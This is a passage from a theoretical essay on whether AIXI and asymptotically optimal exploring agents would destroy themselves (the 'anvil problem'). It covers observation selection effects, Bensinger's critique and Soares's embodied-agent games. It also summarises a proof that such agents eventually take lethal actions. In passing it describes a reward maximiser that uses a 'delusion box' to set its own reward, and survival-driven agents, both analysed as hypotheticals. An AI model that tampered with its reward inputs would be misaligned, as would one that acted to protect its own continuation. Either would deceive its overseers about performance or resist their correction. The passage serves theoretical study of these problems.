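$$\frac{w_{\text{risky}}}{w_{\text{safe}}} = 0.9^{\,n}$$

The odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one are about 0.35 to 1 after 10 steps and 0.005 to 1 after 50. The robot's estimate of the risk at the next step falls from 5% to 2.6% and then to 0.05%. If the risky hypothesis is true, the actual risk is still 10%.

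Such a change in belief can alter a decision. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step, a charging station gives 0.6 with no risk, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Working at the machine forever is worth 1 if it is safe and only about 0.08 if it is risky. At equal odds the average is 0.54, so the robot prefers the charging station. But if the station is locked for the first three steps and the robot survives them at the machine, the average rises to 0.61, so the robot stays at the machine even after the station opens.

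Suppose 1,000 robots are at safe machines and 1,000 are at risky ones, and none knows which kind it has. After 50 steps, all of the first group and about five of the second are still alive. Each survivor believes it has about a 0.5% chance of being at a risky machine, and about 0.5% of them are at one. The survivors are reasoning correctly, in that their beliefs are right on average, but the five still in danger are almost certain they are safe. An outside observer who had seen the other 995 die could warn them, but the five have only their own histories, which contain no deaths.

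Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is biased because only some outcomes leave an observer. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes a similar argument about asteroid impacts and other natural disasters. People cannot find traces of a recent catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so they tend to underestimate the risk.

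Martin and colleagues also prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the probability of death from the actions it actually takes tends to zero. In an environment where the agent has some chance of surviving forever, the true risk along an endless history almost certainly tends to zero too, so the estimate is right in the limit. A robot that faces a 10% risk at every step has no such chance and will never reach the limit. The serious mistakes occur during long but finite runs of luck, when the estimated risk keeps falling but the real risk does not.

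### The cliff

A danger loses weight only if the agent takes the risk and survives. Martin and colleagues contrast this with an agent on a cliff, which can stay or jump. Staying always returns the same percept, and jumping always kills. If the agent never jumps, its odds between "jumping kills" and "jumping is harmless" do not change, just as the robot's odds about the south door did not.

An agent that never jumps off the cliff gets no evidence about jumping, so its belief that jumping kills can persist without confirmation. That is useful here, but the belief needs enough weight from the start. The theorem about avoiding certain death applies to an agent that knows its environment, and AIXI doesn't know that the fall is lethal. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and a harmless jump would lead to a place that gives 1. If AIXI gives "jumping kills" a weight of 0.5, a jump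 is worth 0.5 and AIXI stays. If the weight is 0.3, a jump is worth 0.7, so AIXI jumps and dies without receiving any evidence of its mistake. Excessive optimism about a lethal action is therefore as hard to correct as excessive pessimism.

### Living forever and being immortal

The cautious agent on the cliff may become certain that it will live forever, but this differs from believing that it is immortal. It expects its percepts to continue because it knows it won't jump, whereas an immortal agent's percepts would continue whatever it did. Similarly, someone who never goes near a railway can be confident that no train will hit them without thinking that trains are harmless.

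On-policy convergence makes the agent's predictions accurate only for the actions it takes. The agent can therefore become certain that it will live forever under its policy without learning whether it is immortal, meaning that no action would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI becomes sure of its immortality only by taking risky actions and surviving.

The agent may not have to take every risky action, though, because a single hypothesis can cover many of them. For example, a robot hopping down a long staircase with a cliff at the bottom might have only two hypotheses. On the first, no fall ever kills. On the second, each hop kills with probability 0.1 and the cliff kills for certain. After surviving 50 hops, even by luck, the robot would be almost certain that the cliff is harmless, although it has never jumped off one. If it also had a third hypothesis, that hops are harmless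 but cliffs kill, surviving the hops would not change that hypothesis's weight relative to the first. Whether the robot jumps would then depend on how much weight the third hypothesis had at the start.

### Agents whose only goal is to survive

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers an agent whose goal is survival. The agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Death here means a change to the code, so the agent may lose its original program while percepts keep coming. This "survival agent" scores 1 at each step at which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

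In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, action 1 is harmless, but action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step before the environment restores it. Unlike a fatal fall, this brief death leaves evidence, because the original agent comes back and can see in its history what happened. After enough of these experiences, the agent never chooses action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would not find out. Ring and Orseau support this with an informal argument based on Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring.

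Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, an ordinary reward maximiser that knows its environment behaves exactly like a survival agent if it has a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets it replace its own inputs. The agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. The only remaining threat to that reward is then a change to its code that would stop it from using the box.

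The desire to survive thus gives an agent a reason to avoid whatever it believes will kill it, but no information about what will kill it.

### From the end of percepts to the anvil

To avoid the anvil, AIXI must give enough weight to environments in which a falling anvil ends its percepts or its rewards. It can't learn this from its own death, but it may have indirect evidence, such as seeing an anvil destroy another machine.

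Commenters under *The Problem with AIXI* disagree about how much AIXI could learn in this way. The commenter cromulented argues that watching a twin's destruction would teach AIXI nothing about death, because AIXI's own percepts continue after the twin's end and the event is just another percept. Another commenter, matheist, imagines several copies of AIXItl in a room with mirrors, connected by cables that let each copy read the others' percepts. After an anvil hits one copy, the rest read garbage from its cable. Matheist thinks the simplest explanation of everything the copies have seen might treat all the machines alike, including the one doing the predicting.

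The first argument is too quick. A percept about another machine can change AIXI's predictions about itself, just as opening one door changed the robot's belief about another. The twin's destruction counts against the hypothesis that anvils never harm such machines. But two other hypotheses remain:

- An anvil cuts off the percepts of every machine of this kind.
- An anvil cuts off the percepts of every machine of this kind except the one that supplies AIXI's own.

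As with the exception for the twentieth door, further tests on other machines won't change the odds between these two hypotheses, which depend on the lengths of their programs. Cyan, another commenter, expects the exception to take a lot of extra code, because the program has to single out one piece of the universe. The commenter itaibn0 replies that every hypothesis to which AIXI gives real weight already has to single out this machine, since it must specify where AIXI's percepts come from and where its actions go. Making an exception for the machine may therefore take very little extra code.

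A program can predict a lethal blow without stopping, so it doesn't need the extra instruction that, according to another argument, must make stopping programs longer. It might simulate the laboratory, find no signal in the camera cable after the anvil lands, and send AIXI a black picture with a reward of 0 at every step. By the equivalence theorem, this is as bad for AIXI as receiving no more percepts.

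AIXI can avoid dropping an anvil on itself even if it thinks the anvil is probably harmless. Suppose the untried button in the earlier example is replaced with an anvil, and the lever still gives a reward of 0.5. AIXI gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil brings a reward of 1 at every step. It divides the remaining 0.9 between "no harm to this machine" and "no more reward". If the program for the lethal hypothesis is three bits longer than the one for the harmless hypothesis, the lethal one gets weight 0.1 and the harmless one 0.8. Dropping the anvil is then worth about 0.496, slightly less than the lever, so AIXI doesn't drop it. If the difference is four bits, the value rises to about 0.519 and AIXI drops the anvil.

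## Is the anvil problem peculiar to AIXI?

In the last example, one extra bit of program length decided whether AIXI dropped the anvil. Any agent that weighs hypotheses about an untried action can face a choice this close, so the example alone doesn't show a defect in AIXI. Bensinger and other critics say AIXI has a defect of its own, because no amount of evidence can teach it that its computation is physical. Specialists on AIXI reply that every learner is ignorant of a lethal danger before it strikes. Both arguments are good, but they are mostly about different mistakes.

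### Why it matters what failure does

Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a safe action that gives 0.5 at every step. An untried action may give 1 at every step for ever, and the agent thinks this has probability $p$. If failure means death, trying the action is worth $p\times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p$, so the agent should try only if $p$ is above 0.5. If failure costs just one step of reward, after which the agent goes back to the safe action, trying is worth

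$$p + (1-p)\times 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.55\,p$$

This is more than 0.5 if $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

An agent with $p = 0.2$ should therefore try the action if failure is harmless and avoid it if failure is lethal. If the agent gives probability $q$ to failure being lethal, trying the action is worth $0.2 + 0.8\times(1-q)\times 0.45$, and the agent should avoid it if $q$ is above 1/6. This belief matters more when the agent is more patient. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of $p$ above which the agent should try the action falls to about 1% if failure is harmless but stays at 50% if failure is lethal.

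This calculation doesn't depend on how the agent pictures itself. A robot that knows it is a machine and one that believes it is a ghost will make the same choice if they have the same $p$ and $q$. The dispute about AIXI is over whether its $q$ would be too low and whether evidence could raise it.

### Bensinger's case against AIXI

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests giving the agent a view of its own circuits. A scanner would report the state of each transistor as a 0 or a 1, so the agent could learn how its computations correspond to its hardware. Bensinger accepts that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings, but argues that it would still plan as if its future actions will follow from its present memories, updated by whatever it sees in the meantime. A magnet that wiped those memories would change what the machine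 did next, and AIXI's formula doesn't account for this.

Bensinger contrasts AIXI with himself. If he were about to take a hallucinogen for the first time, he couldn't predict the experience in detail, but he could study what the drug does to other people and to mice. He believes his brain is like theirs, so he could draw conclusions about his own case. This requires what he calls a bridge hypothesis, a belief about which physical states go with which experiences, and he can revise that belief. AIXI instead has a fixed rule that its percept is whatever the environment program prints. It can be uncertain about the program but never about the rule. Bensinger would prefer an agent that looks for a simple, lawful universe in which its data are likely, along with a simple bridge between the two. He admits that this proposal is informal and might have worse flaws than AIXI.

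Xia's best objection is that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so one of them is a program that reasons exactly as Bensinger does. If that program predicts better than the others, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger answers that the program would gain weight only by predicting AIXI's percepts. Rival programs can match all its predictions so far and still predict something quite different about the first serious damage to the hardware, and he expects such rivals to be simpler.

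In his first essay on AIXI, Bensinger supports this expectation by claiming that a hypothesis in which the data suddenly turn blank is always more complex than one in which they turn to garbage. It is doubtful that this always holds, because a program that simulates the laboratory would need extra code to produce garbage rather than blank data.

Readers pointed out that people make fatal mistakes too. Bensinger replied in the comments that an agent can go wrong because it has too little data or because its prior leads it to misread the data it has. AIXI is meant to make only the first kind of mistake, but he claimed that it also makes the second. He said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

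### AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses

Bensinger's point that AIXI can never learn that AIXI exists rests on AIXI being incomputable, which a short argument from on-policy convergence can show. Suppose some program could compute AIXI's next action from any history. Then a second program could run the first and give a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes that action and 1 otherwise. This second program is a computable environment, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses, with some starting weight $w$.

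In this environment AIXI would always get a reward of 0, so its estimate of its own policy's value would shrink to 0. But as in Orseau's proof, the true hypothesis keeps at least its starting weight $w$, and under that hypothesis a policy of doing something else gets a reward of 1 at every step. That policy's estimated value is therefore always at least $w$. AIXI's own policy has the highest estimated value, so its estimated value can't shrink to 0. This contradiction means that no program can compute AIXI.

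AIXI's class also cannot contain a world in which a machine runs AIXI exactly and shows each move on a screen, because AIXI is incomputable. If the class contained that world, anyone could compute AIXI by approximating the world's probabilities from below and waiting until the probability of one of the moves passed 1/2.

AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its class. Those environments can be approximated by guesses that only rise, but a program that acts within a small margin of AIXI's performance, by AIXI's own estimate, needs guesses that can both rise and fall before they settle. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI without this margin may be harder still. The machine that makes the guesses might first have to be able to decide which programs halt. Reflective oracles would remove the mismatch by including the agent among its own hypotheses.

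The mismatch is real, but it explains less of the anvil problem than one might expect. AIXI doesn't need to predict its own every move to learn what an anvil does, since "no more reward after the anvil lands" is a short computable hypothesis. An agent can also make the Cartesian assumption without having the mismatch. For example, a simulated world can easily contain a computer running a ten-line learner that has only two hypotheses. If that learner plans by assuming that it will take the best action at every future step, it will still expect to be choosing actions after an anvil has crushed the computer.

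This assumption is common well beyond AIXI. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning separates the policy from the environment, and nothing in the environment can rewrite the policy.

### What AIXI's defenders say

Bensinger showed drafts of his essays to three AIXI researchers and published their comments anonymously. One called the dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI* far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI. Another rejected its main premise, that an agent must include itself in its hypotheses to deal with such cases. Like Martin and colleagues, this specialist treats the end of all observations as equivalent to seeing "black" for ever with the lowest reward, which AIXI can predict. AIXI may not know that an anvil is bad for it until one falls, but no learner, human or otherwise, can be sure of knowing this in advance. The specialist also suspects that no agent can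 fully understand its own workings, but has no proof.

The same specialist treats damage to the chip as another fact about the environment. Suppose that after step 718, the left-arm command moves the right arm. AIXI will record that it sent the left-arm command, observe the right arm moving, and learn the new connection. For any computable change of this kind, its class already contains an environment that includes the change. This learning assumes that AIXI's history records the command it chose, even if its hardware carried out a different one. Wyeth's formal remedy for altered actions depends on the distinction between chosen and executed commands.

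A commenter on Bensinger's first essay thinks the anvil story conflates two problems. One is how to learn from reward in an environment with traps, where a single mistake can be irreversible. The commenter doubts this has a general solution, because the agent needs either prior knowledge of its particular environment or someone to supervise it. The other is how to make decisions when an action may change the agent itself. The commenter thinks this is easier, at least for computable relatives of AIXI, which can represent themselves as part of the environment.

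This reply is the most useful because it shows that a better self-model wouldn't help the agent with the two unlabelled switches know which one to avoid.

### The comparison with people

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. One of Hutter's reasons is that people have long believed in immaterial souls and mostly still looked after their bodies. Wyeth gives another in a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*. When you write on paper, you see your hand, the pen and the words. AIXI would similarly watch the results of its actions through its camera, and so form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions.

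That exception matters a great deal for an electrode or a drug that acts only on the part left out, but little for an anvil, which crushes the camera and the motors too.

A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* asks whether anyone was intelligent before neuroscience. Human history does show that an agent can stay alive without a correct theory of its own mind, but it doesn't show that AIXI would. Another commenter, V_V, observes that people who believe in an afterlife still wear helmets and go to hospital when ill. Their caution evidently doesn't come from their theory of the soul. It comes partly from feeling pain, and AIXI's definition includes nothing like pain unless a designer builds it into the reward.

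People don't start out cautious enough, either. Cyan, whose argument about exceptions came up earlier, says that without parental supervision, Cyan's children would have been maimed or killed long ago by "exactly that kind of mistake".

AIXI might also learn about destruction from partial losses. The commenter itaibn0 imagines an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data. If an accident destroys one machine, AIXI can no longer see or do anything in that place, but it survives and can learn from this. After it has lost nine machines out of ten, it doesn't need a theory of the self to predict what losing the last one would do. An AIXI on a single machine would have less evidence, though it would learn something similar from losing one of two cameras. Itaibn0 leaves aside the case where someone cuts the cables between the machines, since there would then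 be more than one agent.

### A drug that changes only the agent

So far, the defenders have the stronger argument about anvils. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts or reward, but not an event that changes how it will choose.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, a lever pays 0.8 at every step, and a button next to it pays nothing. There is also a single dose of a drug. Taking it brings a reward of 1 at that step, but from then on, the agent's computer tosses a coin to choose between the lever and the button. AIXI knows that the lever will go on working, and it assumes that it will go on pulling it. It values the drug at

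$$0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.82$$

Never taking the drug is worth 0.8, so AIXI takes it. In fact, the agent will pull the lever only half the time, so the drug is worth $0.1 + 0.9\times 0.4 = 0.46$.

AIXI's beliefs about its environment are entirely correct in this case. The lever still gives a reward of 0.8 to anyone who pulls it. AIXI makes the mistake because it plans using the maxima in its formula, which amounts to assuming that it will choose well later. An agent that knew its environment from the start would make the same mistake if it planned in the same way. So the mistake isn't caused by too little data or a bad prior, and Bensinger's distinction doesn't cover this kind of error.

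V_V points out that AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds in which a certain action makes all the agent's later actions ineffective, and a subprogram inside the world takes over. Believing in such a world could stop AIXI from taking the drug. In this world, the dose would break the motors, and a coin toss would determine how they move, whatever command AIXI sends. This hypothesis is wrong about the cause, because the drug affects the computer, not the motors. But it predicts the right rewards, so under it the drug is worth 0.46. If AIXI gives this hypothesis weight $p$ and gives the rest to "the drug changes nothing", the drug is worth $0.82 - 0.36\,p$. AIXI refuses it once $p$ is above about 5.6%.

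A false hypothesis of this kind can therefore serve in place of a true one, as long as a program can predict how the altered machine will behave. This works for a coin toss and most kinds of damage. An upgrade is harder, because the program would have to predict the choices of a machine that reasons better than the current one.

An exchange in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* involves the same substitution. The commenter dankane imagines that AIXI discovers a computer whose outputs always match its own. To test whether this computer carries out its actions, AIXI makes a trivial change to it when nothing is at stake. Bensinger thinks AIXI would still treat the computer as a tool, like a shovel, and would be less careful with it than with something it took to be itself. Dankane replies that AIXI has reason enough to be careful if it expects to lose all influence on its percepts when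 the computer breaks. Dankane is right about the decision, because a high enough $q$ will lead AIXI to protect the computer whether it regards the computer as itself or as a tool. But AIXI may have no evidence that would make $q$ high enough, so the worry about unprecedented damage remains.

The anvil is therefore a rather poor example of what AIXI can't represent. The drugs that Yudkowsky mentioned in the same comment are a better example.

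### Soares's embodied AIXI

Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for situations in which a physical AIXItl would fail however long it trained. In one of his games, a robot running AIXItl meets a cautious partner. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If the robot exploits a cooperating partner, the robot gets 3 and the partner gets nothing, but working out how to do this takes a lot of computation. Computation heats the robot, and the partner can measure the robot's temperature. If the temperature rises, the partner defects and both get 1.

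A sensible robot would avoid heavy computation, cooperate and get 2. AIXItl can't do this, because it runs through a vast number of programs before every action, even cooperating. It heats up every time and gets 1. Repeating the game doesn't help, since AIXItl's actions don't affect how much it computes.

In another game, the partner will trade goods worth 100 dollars for goods worth 1 dollar. It doesn't trust the robot's word, so it looks at the first eight registers of the robot's memory and trades only if they hold a simple program that is certain to hand over the robot's goods. AIXItl can write only to one output register, so it can't replace its own program with the required one, and the partner never trades with it.

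One commenter objects that the fault is in the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, and that people would fail as well, because nobody can rewrite their own brain by force of will or stop it from giving off heat. Soares answers that an ideal agent should win these games even if people can't. Connecting AIXItl's output to its own code would let it rewrite itself, but after the first step it might no longer be AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply.

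Soares's games expose a limit of AIXItl, but many other programs share it. A chess program that always searches twenty moves ahead would overheat in the first game too. We also learn little about anvils from the games, since the robot only misses out on a reward and is never in danger.

In the comments, Soares makes a claim closer to the anvil problem, that AIXItl wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from interfering with the code that makes its predictions. This is too strong, by the reasoning in the drug example. AIXItl would pay if it gave enough weight to a hypothesis on which the cosmic ray lowered its future reward, even if that hypothesis was wrong about how.

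### Would AIXI really drop the anvil?

Replying to Yudkowsky's original comment many years later, Wyeth wrote that he had never seen the anvil problem argued very rigorously. In his view, one can't assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but this doesn't prove that it will destroy itself. He suggested that an approximation of AIXI might discover that its hardware helped increase its reward, and so defend it. Even so, he thought it reasonable to expect some defective behaviour from an agent with a false picture of its place in the world. As of 2025, he had still found no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, so he investigated the question himself, according to the note announcing his paper with Hutter.

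The dogmatic prior shows that Yudkowsky's claim can't be true of every version of AIXI. The policy of forever pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.5, and never touching the anvil, is computable and its estimated value never gets close to 0, so some universal prior makes AIXI always follow it. Another universal prior makes AIXI pull the lever 99 times and then drop the anvil on itself, because it expects a worse outcome if it doesn't. Whether AIXI drops the anvil therefore depends on its prior, and neither Yudkowsky's comment nor Hutter's reply specifies one.

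## Does more exploration solve the problem?

The delivery robot would find out what is behind the south door if it explored more. Theorists have designed agents that explore enough to correct every mistake of this kind in the long run, in any computable environment. But these agents also try actions that might kill them. Cohen and colleagues proved that if such an agent keeps getting chances to destroy itself, it will eventually do so with probability 1.

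### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two versions of asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Both use $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$, the highest value any policy could still reach in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

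It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Big[V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})\Big] \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives the same reward with probability 1/3. Under the strong version, the agent's probability of pulling the better lever has to approach 1. Under the weak version, only the better lever's share of all pulls has to approach 1, so the agent can deliberately pull the worse lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for ever.

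Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Such a policy would have to keep exploring in case something had changed, but each needless exploration would lower its value by a fixed amount. A randomized policy can explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, so it still explores infinitely often, but the expected loss from exploring at any one step shrinks to zero.

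Under both versions, an agent counts as optimal once it is in a trap where every policy gets 0 reward, because the gap is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that an agent that kills itself on the first step and gets 0 reward from then on is therefore asymptotically optimal.

### Why random exploration falls short

The simplest way to explore is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then. This can be enough in environments with a few states that the agent can observe and revisit, but not in general.

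An agent that takes random actions at a fixed rate keeps losing reward to them, even after it knows which action is best. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, another always gives 0, and the agent picks a lever at random on 10% of steps. On average, half of those picks are wrong, so the agent loses 0.05 reward per step.

If the exploration rate falls over time, the agent may miss rare opportunities. Suppose it tries a door with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, but the door is unlocked only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of tries at those steps is $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots = 1$, and the probability that the agent never tries the door when it is unlocked is about 0.29. Cohen and colleagues point out that a slower decline doesn't solve this, because the environment may contain even rarer events.

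Rewards that take several exploratory steps to reach are harder still to find. Suppose a reward comes only after two exploratory steps in a row, and nothing after the first step shows that the agent is getting closer. If the agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, the probability of two such steps in a row is about $1/t^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent reaches the reward only finitely often, even if it is always reachable. Leike argues that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps that covers nearly all the discount weight.

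A fixed exploration rate can still bring an agent close to the optimum. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, study an agent that predicts its future reward directly, without a model of its environment, and takes a random action with fixed probability $\tau$. They prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, suitable settings keep the agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the long run. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its future reward under its own policy and that $\tau$ is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this allows at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average.

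### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

Three better-known agents use their beliefs to decide when to explore. The cliff example from the earlier section shows how they differ from AIXI. Staying on the cliff gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that jumping kills it and 0.01 to the hypothesis that jumping leads to a place with a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI values a jump at 0.01 and learns nothing new by staying, so it never jumps.

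Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current weights. The agent follows that environment's best policy for an effective horizon, then draws again. On the cliff, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the hypothesis that jumping is rewarded, in which case the agent jumps.

This method works because the true environment's weight doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts something better, the agent will eventually draw that hypothesis and test the prediction. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap goes to zero. It also shows that Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent commits to each test. In the paper's example, the agent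 may take one step along a route that no longer looks worthwhile, and then continue when it should turn back. It does this infinitely often and, at $\gamma=0.9$, loses at least 0.045 of value each time. The paper left open whether the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, though Aslanides and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues later described it that way.

Such thorough testing can greatly reduce reward even when no action is dangerous. Leike and colleagues consider a case in which one lever gives a reward of slightly less than 1, one of many others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If there are 100 other levers and the first gives 0.999, an agent that always pulls the first lever gets 0.1 less than the maximum reward over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and gets about 50 less than the maximum.

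BayesExp explores to gain information, which it measures by how much its weights change. On the cliff, one jump would settle which hypothesis is true, if death shows up as a percept with reward 0. The expected gain is

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \;\approx\; 0.08\text{ bits}$$

At equal weights, the expected information gain from jumping would be 1 bit. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but when the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for an effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time, while the expected gain from jumping stays at 0.08 bits for as long as the agent stays on the cliff. Once the threshold is low enough, BayesExp jumps. It would do so even if neither hypothesis predicted any reward for jumping, since finding out that a fall is lethal is also informative.

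Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the strongly asymptotically optimal agent from the 2019 paper. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each planned to gain as much information as possible. At every step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\Big\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. It also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps ago, so it has some chance of completing each one. But it never commits itself. For a three-step expedition the limit is 1/36 per step, so the chance of choosing to continue it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. On the cliff, with $\eta=1$ and information measured in natural logarithms, the one-step expedition alone gives Inq a 5.6% chance of jumping at every step.

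Inq's prior has finite entropy, so Inq can expect to gain only a finite amount of information. Its probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, while its predictions become accurate for every course of action. The proof requires that the agent not become ever more farsighted, which holds for any fixed discount factor below 1. Inq isn't computable, and no computable policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

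The 2019 paper also tested a computable approximation of Inq on grids with a single reward dispenser. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because they always had a reason to visit new cells. These grids contained no lethal cells, so visiting every cell was a good strategy.

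### The Try Everything lemma

Leike and colleagues had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain "hidden treasure". John Aslanides made a similar point in *AIXIjs* (2017). Cohen and colleagues formalized and proved it.

They need one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: the agent's value never approaches its maximum of 1. The environment can still give a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and $\gamma=0.99$, the value stays close to 0.5.

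The Try Everything lemma applies when a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise it and compute a course of action lasting a fixed number of steps. Under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, carry out that course of action from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose the situation is a green light and the course of action is pressing a button once. For a proof by contradiction, assume that the light turns green infinitely often but the agent presses the button only seven times.

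1. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has pressed the button eight times under a green light. The eighth press, and every step after it, brings a reward of 1.
2. This environment is computable, because a program can run the true environment, count the presses and then change the rewards. The agent's guarantee therefore covers it.
3. The agent never presses an eighth time, so its history has the same probability in both environments, and it behaves the same way in both.
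4. In the second environment, every green light after the seventh press offers a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
5. The gap in the second environment therefore doesn't go to zero. This contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent can't have stopped at seven presses.

The same argument rules out any other finite number. The proof extends by induction to a longer course of action with $m$ steps. If the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from completing all $m$, and the argument for the button shows that it must take that last step infinitely often too.

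Orseau used a similar hidden reward to show that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. In both proofs, the agent's history is consistent with an environment that rewards one more attempt. AIXI can ignore that environment if its weight is small enough, but an asymptotically optimal agent can't, because its guarantee has to hold in every computable environment, however improbable.

### Destruction or incapacity

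The theorem applies to any event $E$ that is "accessible infinitely often", meaning that some recognisable situation occurs infinitely often and a computable policy followed for $k$ steps from there would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The same $k$ and $\varepsilon>0$ have to work every time. If an event doesn't meet this condition, Cohen and colleagues say that it has become inaccessible.

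For example, a robot might pass a hydraulic press every day, and walking into it might destroy the robot with probability 0.2. By the Try Everything lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal robot walks into the press again and again for as long as it survives. After $N$ separate attempts,

$$P(E\text{ has not happened}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this is about 1% after 20 attempts, and it goes to zero as $N$ grows. So with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

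The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the term undefined, because any simple definition invites objections. For instance, an agent that has set up a copy of itself on another machine may not have been destroyed when the first machine stops. In a footnote, they suggest that destruction could mean any history that would lead a particular person to say yes if asked whether the agent was destroyed.

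A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will therefore drop an anvil on its own head if one stays within its reach. Yudkowsky predicted the same behaviour for AIXI, but for a different reason. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent represents itself, so an agent that knew exactly where its circuits were, and was almost certain that the anvil would crush them, would still have to drop it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It applies only if the dangerous situation makes up a positive share of all steps in the long run, as it does when a press is within reach at every thousandth step. If the press is within reach only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the theorem doesn't apply, and a weakly asymptotically optimal agent might avoid the press for ever.

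### How long would such an agent survive?

Suppose an agent picks a fatal action with probability 0.001 at every step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$, and of surviving 5,000 steps about 0.007. An agent with two actions that explores at the rate calculated from Kim and Lee's theorem would pick the fatal one by chance with probability 0.00005 per step, so it would last about twenty times as long. An agent that takes random actions at any fixed rate is certain to die eventually if the fatal action stays available.

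The agent could reduce the probability over time. If it picks the fatal action with probability $1/t$ at each step from step 2 onwards, its chance of being alive after step $T$ is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\dots\times\frac{T-1}{T} \;=\; \frac1T$$

This is 0.1% after 1,000 steps and goes to zero. If the probability is $1/t^2$, the chance of surviving for ever is exactly 1/2.

The difference is that $1/t^2$ has a finite sum and $1/t$ doesn't. But a finite sum also means that the agent would try the action only finitely often, even if the action were harmless. If the action became harmless and started to give a reward of 1 after step 1,000,000, the agent's chance of ever finding out would be about one in a million. When each step's choice is an independent draw, the agent either dies with probability 1 or tries the action only finitely often and loses its guarantee of asymptotic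 optimality, whatever the schedule.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent could follow AIXI's policy for the first billion steps and Inq's after that, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. During those billion steps it would be no more likely than AIXI to jump off a cliff. For a machine with a limited working life, the rate of exploration matters more than asymptotic behavior.

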